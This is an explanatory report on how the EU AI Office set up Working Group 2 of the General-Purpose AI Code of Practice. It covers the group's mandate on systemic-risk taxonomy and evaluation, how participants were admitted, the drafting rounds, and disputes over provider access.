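# The formation and membership of Working Group 2 (systemic risk assessment) of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

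## Why the EU needed a Code of Practice and how the AI Office planned its drafting

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary text that companies can follow to show that they comply with the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The experts led four working groups, set up in 2024 by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the rules on these models. Matthias Samwald chaired Working Group 2, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. The group dealt with how a company should identify and assess the large-scale risks of its most capable models.

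### What the law requires

The rules come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest*, which invited people to join the drafting, restates the Act's key definitions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other developers can build it into many products. Large generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, are typical examples. As a rule of thumb, the AI Office said that a general-purpose model has at least a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model is a "downstream provider".

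Some of these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, which is risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Such risks affect the EU market because of the model's reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They can spread at scale as other companies build on the model.

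That definition is hard to apply to a particular model, so the Act presumes systemic risk once a provider has used more than 10^25 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train a model. A provider may try to show that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as the size of the training data, the number of users, or how autonomously the model can act.

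Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation, give information to downstream providers, adopt a policy to comply with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model against theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents. The Act does not spell out which risks providers must look for or what counts as an adequate evaluation.

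The Code was meant to fill in that detail. Under Article 56, the AI Office must "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The required contents include the type, nature and sources of systemic risks and the procedures for assessing and managing them, in proportion to how severe and probable the risks are. Working Group 2's task comes from these legal requirements. The article also set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but it has no provision for chairs or working groups and leaves open who should write the text.

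### Why lawmakers settled on a voluntary code

In *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, a Euronews opinion article from August 2024, Kai Zenner and Cornelia Kutterer trace the choice to use codes to a dispute at the end of the negotiations on the AI Act. France, Germany and Italy thought it premature to regulate the models themselves and feared for European start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The European Parliament, worried about market concentration and fundamental rights, wanted a comprehensive legal framework. The compromise put general duties in the law and left the specifics to codes and technical standards. Zenner and Kutterer credit the idea of using codes mainly to Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market. France, Germany and Italy had also proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct in a joint paper of November 2023.

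People who took part in or watched those negotiations still disagree about whether this was a sensible division of labour or a retreat. Zenner and Kutterer think flexible codes suit a technology that changes quickly, though they report critics' worry that companies will commit to the minimum and do it late. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with the German organisation LobbyControl, argues that a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023 severely weakened most of the binding obligations on these models and left important safeguards to a voluntary document.

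The EU also needed a code because no harmonised standard existed for general-purpose models, and the Commission had not requested one. EU product law usually relies on such standards, which CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes as operational rules that European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request, with industry experts doing most of the work. The Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to apply from 2 August 2025, with or without a standard. Experience with other parts of the Act suggests that waiting for one would have gone badly. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, legislators gave the late arrival of standards for high-risk AI systems as one reason compliance had been more burdensome than expected.

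The Code is therefore a stopgap with limited legal effect. Providers can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but this is weaker than the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would give them, which would require the authorities to start by assuming that they comply. A provider that declines to sign still has every duty in the Act and must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright rules by other means.

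Providers had a further reason to cooperate, because the Commission could impose its own common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. Under Article 56, the Commission "may" do this, but in the call the European AI Office wrote "may" in one passage and "will" in another.

### Providers first, or an open call

The AI Office's original plan for the drafting is known only from secondhand reports. *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2024), published by the news service MLex on 2 July 2024, reported that external consultants would manage the drafting. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Will European Commission let AI providers write their own rules?*, the notes to a podcast by the news outlet Euractiv, mentions reports of a plan to give the drafting to the industry together with a consultancy, and describes civil society groups as worried about self-regulation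 and the AI Office's lack of transparency. There is little information from the Commission's side. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2024), a law firm's digest for July, records that the Commission was "intensively preparing the process" but does not say who would take part. The later call does not mention an earlier plan.

Members of the European Parliament then wrote a letter. The signatories included Brando Benifei, one of the two members who had steered the Act through Parliament, and, according to Publyon's *EU Digital Policy Update*, the German conservative Axel Voss. The letter was unpublished, but ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) quoted from it on 11 July. The members objected that the Commission meant to "initially involve only" the providers, who could then "define concrete practices on their own terms". They predicted a "restricted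 and short-sighted perspective" if dominant companies shaped the text in isolation, and thought that such a code would have less influence in the rest of the world. Their complaint was about who would be involved in the initial drafting. Publyon's newsletter also mentions a Euractiv report that the AI Office planned a consultative role for civil society, so complete exclusion was probably never the plan.

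There was a reasonable case for starting with the providers. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas civil society, academia and other stakeholders "may support the process". Only providers would sign the Code and carry its duties, and they knew their models best. Nine months was also very little time, and a small group agrees on a text faster than a large one. In September 2024, after the decision had been made, the technology industry association CCIA still argued along these lines in its paper *The AIA Code of Practice*. It wanted precise milestones, predictable rounds of exchanges between the AI Office and providers, and "workable solutions" grounded in the providers' experience.

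A different paragraph of Article 56 also supported the members of Parliament. It directs the AI Office to aim for codes that take due account of all interested parties, "including affected persons". I doubt that a text the providers had framed among themselves would have met that aim, whatever consultation followed. Whoever writes the first draft decides the headings and which risks count, and those who join later can mostly argue only about wording. I expect that advantage would have been large in a group whose job included listing systemic risks.

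Breton replied that participation would be based on an open call. Bertuzzi (2024) reported the reply on 11 July in *EU's AI Office to make open call for help* and had heard that the call might come as early as the following week. The call came on 30 July. Three days later, ANSA (2024) called it a "turning point" after the lawmakers' warning. That may give their letter too much credit. If the call was about a week from launch when Breton replied, his staff had probably begun work on it before the letter became news.

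Under the open call, only providers would also have dedicated workshops with the chairs. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the design "could be seen as a compromise" in which the AI Office brought in civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access.

### What came from the disinformation code

According to Zenner and Kutterer, the AI Office used the EU's experience with its Code of Practice on Disinformation as a blueprint. Large online platforms signed that code in 2018, and many of those who audited it thought the companies had promised too little. Zenner and Kutterer write that the Commission reviewed the code sternly, pushed the companies to do better, involved civil society and "strong-armed" the participants into appointing an independent academic as chair. A stronger version followed in 2022. The first draft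 of the General-Purpose AI Code, from November 2024, names the disinformation code among the texts that informed it.

Both were involved in AI policy themselves. Zenner had worked on the Act's negotiations and ran the office of Axel Voss, who had signed the July letter. Kutterer was managing director of the consultancy Considerati and an adviser to SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk. Their account of the borrowing is still plausible, because the common features are clear: companies sign voluntarily, civil society takes part, and someone from outside the industry presides.

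The AI Office went further than the precedent by having its chairs write the text as well as run the meetings. Zenner and Kutterer therefore call the chairs the "de facto pen holders" and treat their independence as crucial to the Code's credibility. Both still expected the companies to dominate the drafting because of the extra workshops.

Their article dates the AI Office's plan to 30 June 2024, almost certainly a mistake for 30 July, the date of the European Commission's press release *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They describe the same plan as the call, with four working groups and a public consultation, and on 11 July Breton was still promising that a call would come.

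### The plan of 30 July 2024

The AI Office opened the call and a public consultation in parallel, and gave applicants until 25 August to come forward. Those it admitted would form the Plenary, the body of all participants, which would divide into four working groups: one on transparency and copyright, and three on different aspects of systemic risk. The European AI Office envisaged these steps:

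| Step | Planned date | What was to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Call and consultation | From 30 July 2024 | Applicants ask to join; stakeholders send in views and material |
| Kick-off Plenary | September 2024 | The AI Office explains the procedure and each group's topics |
| First draft | After the kick-off | The chairs write it from the consultation responses |
| Three drafting rounds | Up to April 2025 | Participants comment at online meetings or in writing within two weeks; providers also meet the chairs in workshops |
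| Closing Plenary | April 2025 | The chairs' final text is presented; providers can say whether they expect to use it |
| Assessment | After publication | The AI Office and the AI Board judge whether the Code is adequate |

This sequence of steps addressed the lawmakers' main objection, at least in principle, because the first draft would draw on responses from all sides instead of starting from the providers' own text. The closing meeting was due only days or weeks before the legal deadline, which left almost no room for delay, and the Code came out more than two months late.

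### What the AI Office kept for itself

The European AI Office kept control of several parts of the process even as it opened it to others. It would decide who was eligible for the Plenary and appoint the chairs and vice-chairs. It would also supply the proposal from which Working Group 2 was to develop its risk taxonomy, the list of systemic risks that providers must consider. It kept the template for summaries of training data entirely in-house. It was at first slightly unclear who would write the draft Code. The call gave the drafting to the chairs, but in its press release of the same day, the Commission referred to "the Commission's upcoming draft".

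The AI Office also chose the contractors, which Euronews (2025) named as the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Under the call, contractors would help with logistics and administration, including "consolidating inputs". Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl saw a conflict of interest, since Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help bring its Copilot assistant to French companies, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several model providers. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. The campaigners' sources said the contractors organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising comments gives some influence over what a busy chair reads,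 but the campaigners' investigation presented no evidence that the contractors wrote any of the Code.

The AI Office shared the power to judge the finished Code with the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under the original 2024 wording of Article 56, the two would assess whether the Code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish their conclusion. The Commission could then approve the Code by an implementing act, a binding decision that would give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission and the Board found the Code adequate in 2025.

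Whether the Commission can assess parts of a code separately was later disputed. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Code exempted providers from some of the Act's requirements on recording energy consumption. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission had replied that it could only find the Code as a whole adequate or inadequate. The Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, opened an inquiry in early 2026 and asked the Commission to justify that position and explain how it would decide whether to approve the Code by implementing act. In July 2026 legislators rewrote the Act's paragraph on assessing codes. The Commission now makes the assessment itself, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and can no longer give a code general validity.

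## What Working Group 2 was asked to do, beside the other three groups

In the call, the European AI Office asked Working Group 2 to detail the risk taxonomy, starting from the Office's proposal, and to work out "relevant technical risk assessment measures, including model evaluation and adversarial testing".

The taxonomy task was to decide what a provider must look for. The Act asks the Code to cover the type, nature and sources of systemic risks, so a list of headings would not have been enough. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) treats the type as the harm itself, such as cyber offence. The nature is how the harm unfolds: suddenly or gradually, openly or unseen, intentionally or accidentally. The sources are whatever gives rise to it, including what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how the company releases it.

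The assessment task was to set out how providers must look for systemic risks. Model evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. Besides adversarial testing, the methods include question sets, simulations and "human uplift" studies, which measure how much the model helps people with a task. The group also had to write rules on the quality of evaluations, because a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Under the first draft, providers would give testers enough time, access and computing power, test the model's full abilities, and search for unlisted dangers. The chairs left open what would show that an evaluation had been thorough enough, and asked participants for their views.

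The group's title was "Risk identification and assessment measures for systemic risks" in the call and "Risk identification and assessment, including evaluations" in the Commission's announcement of 30 September 2024, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted. The phrase "including evaluations" did not add a task, since the group's tasks in the call already included model evaluation, and it was gone by the first draft in November. It was probably added to show participants where testing would be discussed.

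### The four groups compared

The table matches each mandate with the duties it was meant to detail, though the call does not assign parts of Article 55 to particular groups.

| Group | Subject | Article of the Act | Providers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | 53 | All, with exemptions from transparency duties for some open-source models |
| 2 | Identifying and assessing risks | 55(1)(a) and (b) | Those with systemic-risk models |
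| 3 | Technical safeguards, including cybersecurity | 55(1)(b) and (d) | Those with systemic-risk models |
| 4 | Internal governance and incident reporting | 55(1)(b) and (c) | Those with systemic-risk models |

Group 1 could work largely on its own, because its rules had a separate legal basis and applied to many more companies. The other three groups worked on rules that came from a single article and applied to only a handful of companies, and most of the text came from these groups. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) counts two commitments for all providers and 16 for those with systemic-risk models. Of the 16, four covered risk assessment, two technical mitigation and nine governance, and one was general. That count understates Working Group 2's share of the work, since the single commitment on analysing risks contained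 at least 14 detailed measures.

Point (b) of Article 55(1) requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, so the AI Office split a single legal duty between groups 2 and 3. Point (a) also combines the two tasks, as it requires adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating" risks. The AI Office therefore chose this division itself. It said it had four groups to allow focused discussions on specific topics.

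### One risk, followed through the groups

Suppose a provider is about to release a model that may help criminals break into computer networks. Working Group 2 names this risk and says how to test for it. Every version of the Code lists "cyber offence", so a provider that signs cannot decide that the subject is irrelevant to its model. To test for it, evaluators might let the model attack a simulated network with the tools and computing power that a real attacker would give it.

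Group 3 sets the safeguards. The provider could train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters around it, and guard its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, since a thief could remove the other protections. Group 4 decides who at the provider is responsible. Under the first draft, executives and the board would each have duties and resources for managing the risk, and staff would report serious incidents to the AI Office.

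The division becomes awkward when someone has to decide how much hacking ability is too much. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives an example of such a limit. In this example, a provider treats the risk as unacceptable if its model can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. Before the model reaches that point, the provider must protect it to a demanding security level defined by the research organisation RAND. The chairs noted that such protection did not yet exist, and offered the example only to show what a limit might look like. To set a real limit, a provider has to know both what its tests can measure and which safeguards would be good enough, so neither group could settle the matter alone.

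The drafts show several provisions moving across the boundaries:

- Severity tiers, the graded levels of danger, began under risk assessment, while the safeguards for each tier stood under technical mitigation. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs moved the tiers into a commitment shared by all three groups.
- The decision whether to release a model stood under technical mitigation in the first two drafts. In the third, it moved to risk assessment under the name "systemic risk acceptance determination".
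- The report on each model's test results and safeguards began under technical mitigation, moved to the shared part and ended up under governance.
- Testing by outside experts stayed under governance in all three drafts, although it is plainly a form of evaluation.

These headings show where a rule was placed, not which chair wrote it. But they suggest that Working Group 2's subject expanded from measuring a risk to also setting out how a provider judges whether the risk is acceptable.

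### Whether assessment and mitigation belonged apart

Separating risk assessment from mitigation had advantages. Measuring what a model can do and securing a data centre take different skills, and people could follow the discussion that matched their own. Assessors who do not also have to supply the remedy have less reason to skew their findings to fit the remedies available. The chairs also noted in the second draft that, in select cases, a provider might be able to assess a risk but not mitigate it. A group responsible for both might have been tempted to leave such a risk off the list.

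The main difficulty is that the work is cyclical, so rules on testing and rules on safeguards depend on each other at nearly every step. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which a provider identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the provider adds safeguards and starts again. Evaluators must also test the safeguards themselves, including against people who try to break them. In the cyberattack example, the provider would need to know what the model can do with its filters in place and what it can do once an attacker has got round them.

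Drafting in separate groups also left the text somewhat disorganized. The chairs wrote in the second draft that they had spent their time mainly on individual provisions, "rather than ensuring all the parts of the Code seamlessly fit together". In the third, they reported removing significant overlap from the commitment on assessing risks throughout a model's life. The short timetable was surely part of the cause, and a single group might also have produced a disorganized text. Still, separate groups seem poorly suited to organizing a rulebook, though they seem a sensible way to collect comments from hundreds of people.

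### From three groups to one chapter

The final Code does not keep the division into four working groups. In the third draft, the nine chairs and vice-chairs of groups 2, 3 and 4 had already signed a joint introduction to a single "Safety and Security Section". This became the Safety and Security chapter in July 2025, with all nine names on its cover and ten commitments instead of 16. Group 1's text became two chapters. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Transparency and Copyright as the parts for all providers, and Safety and Security as the part for providers of models with systemic risk.

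The chapter roughly follows the order in which a provider would write down its overall approach, identify and analyse the risks, judge whether they are acceptable, apply safeguards, and report to the AI Office. Working Group 2's subject is now covered by Commitments 2 to 4, which Samwald and colleagues together define as "systemic risk assessment", and by the appendices on kinds of risk and on model evaluations. The definitions still distinguish assessment from mitigation, but a provider no longer has to combine three sets of rules to see what to do about cyberattacks.

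### How the list of risks changed

The taxonomy was the part of the first draft most clearly assigned to Working Group 2. COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), a copy of the participants' feedback form, lists the taxonomy under that group alone and the rules for systemic-risk models under groups 2, 3 and 4 jointly.

The first draft listed six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic:

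- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control over powerful autonomous models
- the use of models to automate AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

Providers "may" identify other systemic risks, such as large-scale invasions of privacy. The chairs asked participants which criteria should make a risk systemic, and how the list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

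In the second draft, the chairs folded automated AI research into loss of control, which left five risks, and published the considerations they had used "to create this taxonomy". That wording suggests they had done much more than edit the AI Office's proposal. They asked whether a risk was specific to the most advanced capabilities, whether it could spread quickly or be undone, whether it was recognised in major international frameworks, and whether a provider could realistically assess it. The AI Office added a note saying that the list might ultimately belong in its own guidelines, because the meaning of systemic risk must be the same for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code. The list stayed in the Code, but the note shows that the AI Office still claimed the right to decide the matter.

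Some critics thought the list had the wrong emphasis from the start. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, warned in its comments on the first draft, titled *EU AI Act*, that risks with better recent evidence would probably get too few resources. It repeated its objection to the selected risks in its comments on the third draft, which had the same title.

The third draft, of March 2025, cut the required list to four: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It moved discrimination to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration", alongside privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. The description of manipulation no longer mentioned elections or democratic values. A provider still had to select a risk from the appendix if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific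 to the model's high-impact capabilities, but the provider made that judgement. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that outside assessors had to examine only the risks the provider had identified.

### The negotiators' letter of March 2025

Eight people who had negotiated the AI Act objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy. They included Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, who had also signed the July 2024 letter about who would draft the Code, and Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the member states. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), cites a 25 March MLex report on the negotiators' concerns.

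The negotiators complained that assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become entirely voluntary, which they had never intended. In their view, the drafters had confused the question of which models pose systemic risk with the question of which risks providers must assess. A model counts as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, but its provider must then assess every kind of systemic risk that the Act names, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The negotiators thought it undemocratic to narrow a law through a code of practice, and asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

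The chairs had given their reasons in the third draft, before the letter. They had narrowed the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the removed risks serious, but considered them "better addressed" by other parts of the AI Act or by other laws, including the EU's rules on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

The argument about capabilities has a firm basis in the Act, which defines systemic risk first as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. Much weaker models can also discriminate or leak personal data. But the same definition names fundamental rights, and the Center for Democracy & Technology cited research in which larger models were more prejudiced against African-American English, even though they understood it better. Some risks to rights may therefore grow with a model's capabilities.

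The argument from other laws is weaker. The Center pointed out that the platform law requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most of the AI Act's safeguards for rights apply to finished AI systems, and a product built on a risky model may not fall into any regulated category.

The final text partly adopted the negotiators' position. Providers must now list possible risks under the five headings in the Act's definition of systemic risk, one of which is fundamental rights. Samwald and colleagues name discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material among the examples that providers "will draw upon", and the description of manipulation again mentions democratic processes. The four risks that every provider must treat as systemic did not change. For any other risk, the provider still makes the first decision on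 whether it is systemic. It must fully analyse discrimination, for instance, only if it concludes that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, affects the EU market significantly and can spread at scale.

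## How participants were admitted and what they could do

Anyone who wanted to argue about that list of risks from inside the process first had to join the Plenary. Organisations had less than four weeks, in the middle of the European summer holidays, to hear about the call of 30 July 2024 and collect their evidence before the deadline of 25 August. The parallel consultation stayed open longer. SAA's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), the response of a body representing film and television authors, reproduces the consultation form, on which the AI Office notes that it had moved the closing date from 10 to 18 September. The Office did not move the deadline for joining the Plenary, so someone who first heard of the Code in September could still send in views for the first draft but could not attend the meetings about it.

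### The eligibility tests

Applicants had to supply the proof that they were eligible. Every organisation also needed an entry in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of bodies that try to influence its policies. Beyond that, the European AI Office set a different test for each kind of applicant:

| Applicant | Link to the EU | What else the applicant had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose AI models | Existing or planned operations | That it meets the Act's definition of a provider |
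| Downstream providers and other industry | Existing or planned operations | A legitimate interest in the Code |
| Academics, independent experts and expert organisations | None | Expertise in at least one working group's topic |
| Civil society, rightsholder and other stakeholder organisations | An establishment or physical presence | A legitimate interest, and that it represents an affected group |

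A hypothetical US developer with no product in the EU could not join just by saying that it hoped to enter the European market one day. It had to demonstrate "genuine steps", for instance that it had released a model in the US and had begun to set up a European office or appoint a legal representative. With that evidence, it would join as a provider, which also gave it a place in the separate workshops with the chairs.

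A researcher in Toronto who studies how to test AI models would have found it easier to qualify. She could have proved her expertise with her publications or her university post, and she would have needed no connection with the EU. She would have taken part as an individual, not on behalf of her university. Admitting such researchers was useful to Working Group 2, which needed specialists regardless of where they worked.

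An individual rightsholder, such as a novelist who feared that companies had trained models on her books, would probably not have been admitted, because she represented only herself. The AI Office encouraged individual rightsholders to work through a representative body, such as the European Writers' Council, which took part. If the novelist had also published research on copyright and AI, she could have applied as an expert instead.

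The AI Office justified the EU requirement on the grounds that the AI Act is meant to regulate the EU's internal market. It reasoned that the Code would affect stakeholder organisations only if they were present in the EU. The requirement was stricter for campaign groups than for companies. A foreign software firm could qualify through planned operations in the EU or a commercial agreement with a European partner, while a foreign consumer group had to be present there already. However, the expert category also admitted organisations with relevant expertise from anywhere in the world.

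### What it meant to belong to Working Group 2

Once admitted, participants chose their own working groups and could join as many as they liked. Working Group 2 had no entry test of its own, and only its chair and vice-chairs were selected. The AI Office expected participants to follow the meetings of each group they joined and contribute to its drafts. On the feedback form for the first draft, which COMMUNIA posted online, participants were to tick the groups they were in. An organisation's contact person was to tick the groups of all its representatives, so a large organisation could easily be in all four working groups.

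There is no published list or count of the group's members. The European Commission published a list of organisations for the Plenary as a whole, and its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page links to it. In the call, the AI Office had said only that it "might" publish the names of participants. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council told Corporate Europe Observatory that she had asked for a full list of individuals and never received one. To find allies, she wrote down the names she saw on the screen during meetings and looked people up afterwards. For a later code, on labelling AI-generated content, the Commission published minutes of the working group meetings and a participant list.

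The number of written responses gives a rough idea of the group's size. Participants submitted about 150 responses to the Working Group 2 form on the second draft and about 107 on the third. The group was probably larger, because one response could come from an organisation with several representatives, and some members will have listened without submitting a response.

A few contributors have identified themselves. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, addressed its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) to groups 2, 3 and 4. In *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, contributors concerned with accessibility describe their part in those two groups. They wanted risk assessments to cover the effects of models on people who need care, and evaluations to report practical measures such as how long a screen reader takes to respond. The chairs had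 to fit subjects as different as accessibility, cyberattacks and biological weapons into one text.

Others have said they joined the Plenary but did not name a working group. The Portuguese law firm VdA announced that the AI Office had accepted Magda Cocco and Iakovina Kindylidi as independent experts. The word "independent" meant little for ordinary participants, who had to prove expertise but, unlike the chairs, did not have to declare their interests.

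### The consultation and the kick-off

The consultation form covered the topics of all four working groups. Its section on systemic risk had separate headings for the risk taxonomy and for risk identification and assessment, the two parts of Working Group 2's task. Respondents could limit their answers to the parts they knew about and attach one document. The AI Office supplied a template for that document, arranged by working group, which made it easier to pass material to the right chairs.

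The Plenary met for the first time on 30 September 2024, twelve days after the consultation closed. According to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), nearly 1,000 people joined online, and only eligible applicants who had signed up by 25 August could attend. The AI Office presented the first results from the consultation, which had drawn almost 430 submissions.

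### The drafting rounds as they happened

The next meeting, on 23 October, was a workshop for providers only. They discussed the future Code with the chairs and vice-chairs, who planned to ask guiding questions based partly on the providers' consultation answers. Groups 2, 3 and 4 shared a single session. The first draft appeared three weeks later, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) lists the consultation and this workshop as its two sources. Anyone could respond to the consultation, but only providers also discussed the Code with the chairs before there was a draft.

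Three rounds of comment followed:

| Draft | Published | Working group meetings | Written comments due | Days to comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 18–21 November | 28 November | 14 |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 13–17 January 2025 | 15 January | 27 |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | Week of 17 March | 30 March | 19 |

After each set of group meetings, a Plenary heard a summary. The chairs also presented their work to the AI Board and the European Parliament in December. They received 354 written submissions in the first round, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

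The second round gave participants the most days to comment, but they included Christmas and New Year. Working Group 2 was to meet on 15 January, the day written comments were due, so members had almost no time to use what they heard from the chairs in their comments. Working Group 4 was to meet a day after the deadline. The providers' next workshop was in the week of 20 January, so they could still make their case to the chairs after the form had closed.

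The third draft was due in the week of 17 February and arrived about three weeks late. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that the AI Office did not explain the delay and that the text appeared in their mailboxes without notice. They also said they sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the document under discussion. The European Writers' Council complained privately to the Commission about a "rushed procedure".

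According to the Commission, participants in the meetings could give verbal feedback, question the chairs and answer the chairs' polls. But participants told the campaigners that they could not unmute themselves or use a chat, and had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, where others voted on them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Both accounts can be true, because a few people with speaking slots gave verbal feedback while the rest could vote or react with emojis. With hundreds of people online, a system like this was unavoidable, but it favoured questions with wide appeal, so a specialist with a narrow point about how to run an evaluation was better off putting it in writing.

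After March the chairs finished the text without another public round. A timeline by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) lists an AI Board meeting on 30 June, a further provider workshop on 2 July and the closing event on 3 July. According to an internal document Euronews had seen shortly before, the workshop would cover the final text and the "benefits of signing the Code". The Code came out a week after the closing event.

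### How many people took part

The European Commission's press release gave a total of "over 1,000 stakeholders", but the AI Office counted more than 1,400 "involved in the drafting process" in a farewell email to participants on the day of publication. CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces the email, which also lists 18 working group meetings and plenaries and more than 1,600 feedback responses.

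The totals of over 1,000 and 1,400 are compatible, but they probably cover different groups of people. The lower figure matches the size of the Plenary, which the Commission consistently put at around 1,000, including representatives of member states and observers. The higher figure may also include people who answered the consultation without joining the Plenary, or who replaced a colleague. Adding the 430 or so consultation submissions to the Plenary's 1,000 members gives roughly 1,400, although many Plenary members must also have answered the consultation. The AI Office gave no breakdown, so this explanation is a guess.

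The figure of 1,600 counts responses rather than respondents. One participant could comment on all three drafts, and from the second draft on, the AI Office used separate forms for general comments and for particular groups.

Most of these totals count people, but Corporate Europe Observatory's figure of nearly 400 counts approved organisations. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) calculated that 11% of participants represented civil society organisations, while nearly half came from industry.

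### The dispute over access

On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl alleged that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. Their main evidence was the provider workshops. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees. About 350 other organisations could take part only in the working groups and plenaries. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop and got one after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said the organisers told attendees that only minor changes were still possible.

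The AI Office announced the workshops in the call. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explained that providers were the Code's main addressees and should be able to discuss it directly with the chairs. This argument is reasonable, and it mattered in practice for Working Group 2, because a chair has to ask the people who run evaluations how long a thorough one takes and how much computing power it needs. But independent evaluators also know this, and are more likely to point out weaknesses in a company's tests. They had no comparable workshop while the first two drafts were open for comment.

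The workshops were closed and ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. To compensate, the AI Office promised to send high-level minutes to every Plenary participant, and the Commission repeated the promise in December 2024. By the end of April 2025, six months after the first workshop, participants had received none, according to the campaigners' sources, although the Commission's files do contain minutes of workshops. If the sources are right, the failure to send them out is the most damaging part of the complaint, because the AI Office could easily have kept its promise.

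The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that no one had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second statement is hard to accept, because the Commission's own announcements describe workshops for providers in addition to the Plenary. The Commission could have defended this difference, as the AI Office had done earlier, instead of denying it.

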